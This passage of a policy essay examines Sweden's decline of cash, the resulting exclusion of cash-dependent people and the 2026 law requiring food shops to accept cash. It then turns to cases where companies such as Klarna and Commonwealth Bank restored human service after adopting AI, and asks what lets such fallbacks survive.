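Most Swedes have probably gained from the shift away from cash, since seven households in ten say they could manage without it. For *Kontanternas värde*, Halldenius and Petersén (2024) interviewed 22 people in Malmö who depended on cash because of poverty or social exclusion, and 13 staff and volunteers from organisations that meet such people. None of the 22 had BankID, the bank-issued electronic ID needed for most online public services.

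Halldenius and Petersén describe a "lock-in effect". Their interviewees were shut out of the digital economy and confined to a shrinking number of cheap shops and services, where cash worked almost like a local currency. One volunteer described asylum seekers who couldn't pay on the bus and had to walk across the city with their children, which could use up the few hours they were allowed for laundry.

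In an article about the same research, Petersén and Halldenius report that homeless people who slept in their cars couldn't use cashless parking meters, so they paid people who had smartphones to do it for them, at a substantial extra cost. One woman said "I felt like a thief" about learning at the till, with her grandchild beside her, that the shop didn't accept cash for the present she had saved up to buy the child.

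The researchers set out to interview people who depended on cash, so the interviews can't show how many such people there are. But they do show that people can lose the ability to manage their affairs without losing any skill. Halldenius and Petersén call this "constructed incompetence", because the interviewees needed help only after society had changed.

Joining the digital system can be difficult too. Swedish consumers have a right to a basic payment account, but a bank may refuse or close one if providing it would break anti-money-laundering rules. In some cases, the bank must give two months' notice before closing an account, but an appeal to the consumer disputes board often takes about six months. A customer who appealed on the day she got the notice could spend about four months without an account, unless another bank accepted her.

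### Who wanted cash to disappear?

No single actor planned the decline of cash in Sweden. Halldenius and Petersén note that the country had no political goal of abolishing cash, but they say the banks pushed for the change in several ways. The banks had good reason to, since their cash costs fell by 80 per cent, or 2.7 billion kronor, between 2009 and 2021, according to the Riksbank's *Banks' costs for providing payment services*.

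Groups representing public transport workers, banks and merchants also lobbied against cash and had a large effect on public opinion, the researcher Niklas Arvidsson says in Visa's *Future of money*. Visa has a commercial interest in the subject, but the security motive he describes is plausible, since people who handle cash risk being robbed. Small businesses that have stopped accepting cash give security as their main reason.

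In Sweden, cash is legal tender, but freedom of contract generally lets shops refuse it, as the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains. In Denmark, retailers must accept cash, according to ERIA, an Asian economic research institute. Danes still used it for only 8 per cent of their latest purchases, not much more than Swedes. Requiring shops to accept cash evidently doesn't get people to use it, but it protects those who want to.

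The Swedish case fits most of the argument about gradual loss. Digital payments are better by the usual measures, and the Riksbank's cost study explicitly leaves out benefits of cash such as resilience and inclusion. Each bank or shop that dropped cash saved money or trouble, and the remaining cash services became harder to sustain. The case fits less well with the premise that nobody chose the result, because the banks wanted less cash and got it, and legislators left shops free to refuse it, though none of them seems to have wanted homeless people to pay strangers for help with parking.

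Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, in *Old Soldiers Never Die*, thought the decline of cash seemed irreversible because people prefer to pay digitally. A libertarian could cite the same preference as a reason not to reverse the decline.

### Parliament steps in

The share of Swedes who disliked the decline of cash rose from 36 per cent in 2022 to almost half in 2023, and was about the same in 2025. The Riksbank links the rise partly to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March 2026 the bank advised households to keep about 1,000 kronor per adult at home, enough for a week's essential purchases according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

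Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts have had to accept cash, with some exceptions. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* adds that banks must provide enough places across the country for consumers to deposit cash.

The duty on shops to accept cash can't have changed much so far. In the April survey, 95 per cent of grocers already accepted it, the same share as in 2020, so full compliance could add at most five percentage points. Acceptance fell from 88 to 75 per cent over the same period in shops selling things like clothes and furniture, but the law doesn't cover them.

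Staunstrup points out that nobody supervises the new duty and that shops face no penalty for ignoring it. That is a weakness in the law, but the article's only specific example of refusal is one of Coop's 800 supermarkets, which stopped taking cash after repeated robberies. The law allows exemptions for safety, so this example is little evidence that shops are widely defying it.

A shop that has only self-service checkouts doesn't have to take cash, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). A grocer who replaces the last cashier with machines is therefore exempt too. If AI makes unstaffed shops cheaper to run, more shops could become exempt without any change in the law.

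The new law also does not cover public services. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) describes a government inquiry's proposal that people should be able to pay health care, passport and driving licence fees in cash. Parliament only asked the government to investigate the idea. A Ukrainian refugee in the Malmö research, who had no bank account, had been worrying about a bill from a health clinic. The law does not give people in that position the right to pay such a bill in cash.

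An earlier rule on access to cash shows how banks can meet a legal standard while the service fails. They must ensure that at least 99.7 per cent of the population lives within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. Between May and September 2025, up to 30 per cent of Bankomat's machines were out of order at times, and some counties had only one or a few working. The banks still met the standard, largely because it counts ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41 per cent of withdrawal points that December. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if the shop has enough in the till. A constitutional right to an offline life, like Geneva's, could fail in the same way if officials chose the wrong measure of compliance.

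The new law is meant both to help people excluded from digital services and to keep payments working in a crisis. These aims may diverge. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announced that, also from 1 July, more people could pay for essential goods by card when data connections fail. This helps cardholders in a crisis but not people without cards. If it works well, the majority will have less reason to pay for a cash network, and people who depend on cash every day could lose their most powerful supporters.

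### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have restored human service after replacing it with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered quality. Klarna started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

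In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer phone calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision, and in August the bank reversed it, apologised and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs. Customers may have benefited too, but any benefit depended on employees who still had some bargaining power.

Job applicants have limited freedom to refuse screening software. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants. Workday denies discriminating. Applicants who object to such software can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if the other employers don't use it. If Mobley wins, the software might become fairer, but applicants might still be unable to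 choose a human recruiter.

Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from using AI alone to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to decide. As with loan reviews, the value of this requirement depends on how carefully that person examines the case.

| Service | What happened to the fallback | What restored or preserved it |
|---|---|---|
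| Cash in Swedish food shops | Nearly all shops kept accepting it | The shops' own choice, then law |
| Cash in other Swedish shops | Acceptance fell from 88% to 75% in six years | Nothing so far |
| Paying Swedish bills over the counter | 95% fewer places since 2017 | Nothing so far |
| Human agents at Klarna | The company hired some again | Concern about quality |
| Phone staff at Commonwealth Bank | The bank reversed 45 job cuts | Union pressure |
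| Human screening of job applicants | Mobley's lawsuit may not restore it | Nothing so far |
| Human decisions on refusing care in California | Insurers must provide them | Law |

These AI cases attracted attention because somebody fought back or changed course, so they can't show how often fallbacks return. A survey like the Riksbank's would measure this better. It could ask people whether they had tried to reach a person instead of an AI system, whether they had succeeded and how long it took. A company's own records would include customers who asked for a person but could miss those who gave up.

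### What helps a fallback survive

Swedish banks offer some support for the claim that a fallback lasts longer when its provider can exclude people who don't pay for it. People can still pay bills over the counter at 32 places open to everybody, and at 190 local savings bank branches that offer the service only to their own customers. Those customers bring the bank other business, which may help pay for the counter. But savings banks may differ from other banks in ways that matter more, so the comparison is only suggestive.

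An alternative is also easier to keep when its fixed costs are low. A grocer who already employs a cashier can accept banknotes fairly cheaply. All the large Swedish petrol chains with staffed stations take cash, so the Riksbank thinks requiring them to would cost them little. A national network of cash machines, by contrast, needs vans, depots and guards even when few people use it. An off switch on a thermostat or speed limiter costs even less to keep than a cash till, because nobody has to staff it.

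The value of rival suppliers is harder to judge. For several years, Loomis was the only company transporting cash in Sweden. The failures of 2025 began when Bankomat took over the transport for its own machines, so adding a second operator initially made things worse. Two established operators might have been able to cover for each other, but a shrinking market makes it harder for both to stay in business.

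Fallbacks also seem more likely to survive when people who don't normally use them might one day need them. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* found that 85 per cent of businesses selling essential goods accepted cash, compared with 45 per cent of those selling building materials. Almost anyone might need cash to buy food during a power cut. The bill-payment counters, which mainly served people who had no account or struggled with online banking, have nearly all closed.

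### When people are worse at the job

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank brought people back because AI had not replaced them as well as expected. If an AI system had done the whole job better and more cheaply, neither company would have had this reason to do so. Some customers would still want to talk to a person for its own sake, but they might have to pay much more, and a company could save money by not offering it.

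Cash is also unusually easy to restore. Parliament can order shops to accept it, and cashiers already know how to count it. If hospitals had stopped training doctors to work without AI, Parliament couldn't produce experienced ones within a year. Swedes who gave up cash also kept their jobs, their votes and the ability to decide what to buy, all of which they could use to bring cash back. That makes the Swedish record a poor guide to what would happen if AI took over most work.

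The Riksbank's 2026 report describes a payment system that could make buying without an AI agent too slow to be a useful fallback. A fan signs an instruction setting a maximum price and other conditions, and an AI agent buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale. A fan without an agent is still allowed to buy tickets herself, but if enough other people use agents, the concert could sell out before she has typed in her card number. To give her a real chance, the seller would have to set aside some tickets for people buying without agents or slow the sale down for everyone.
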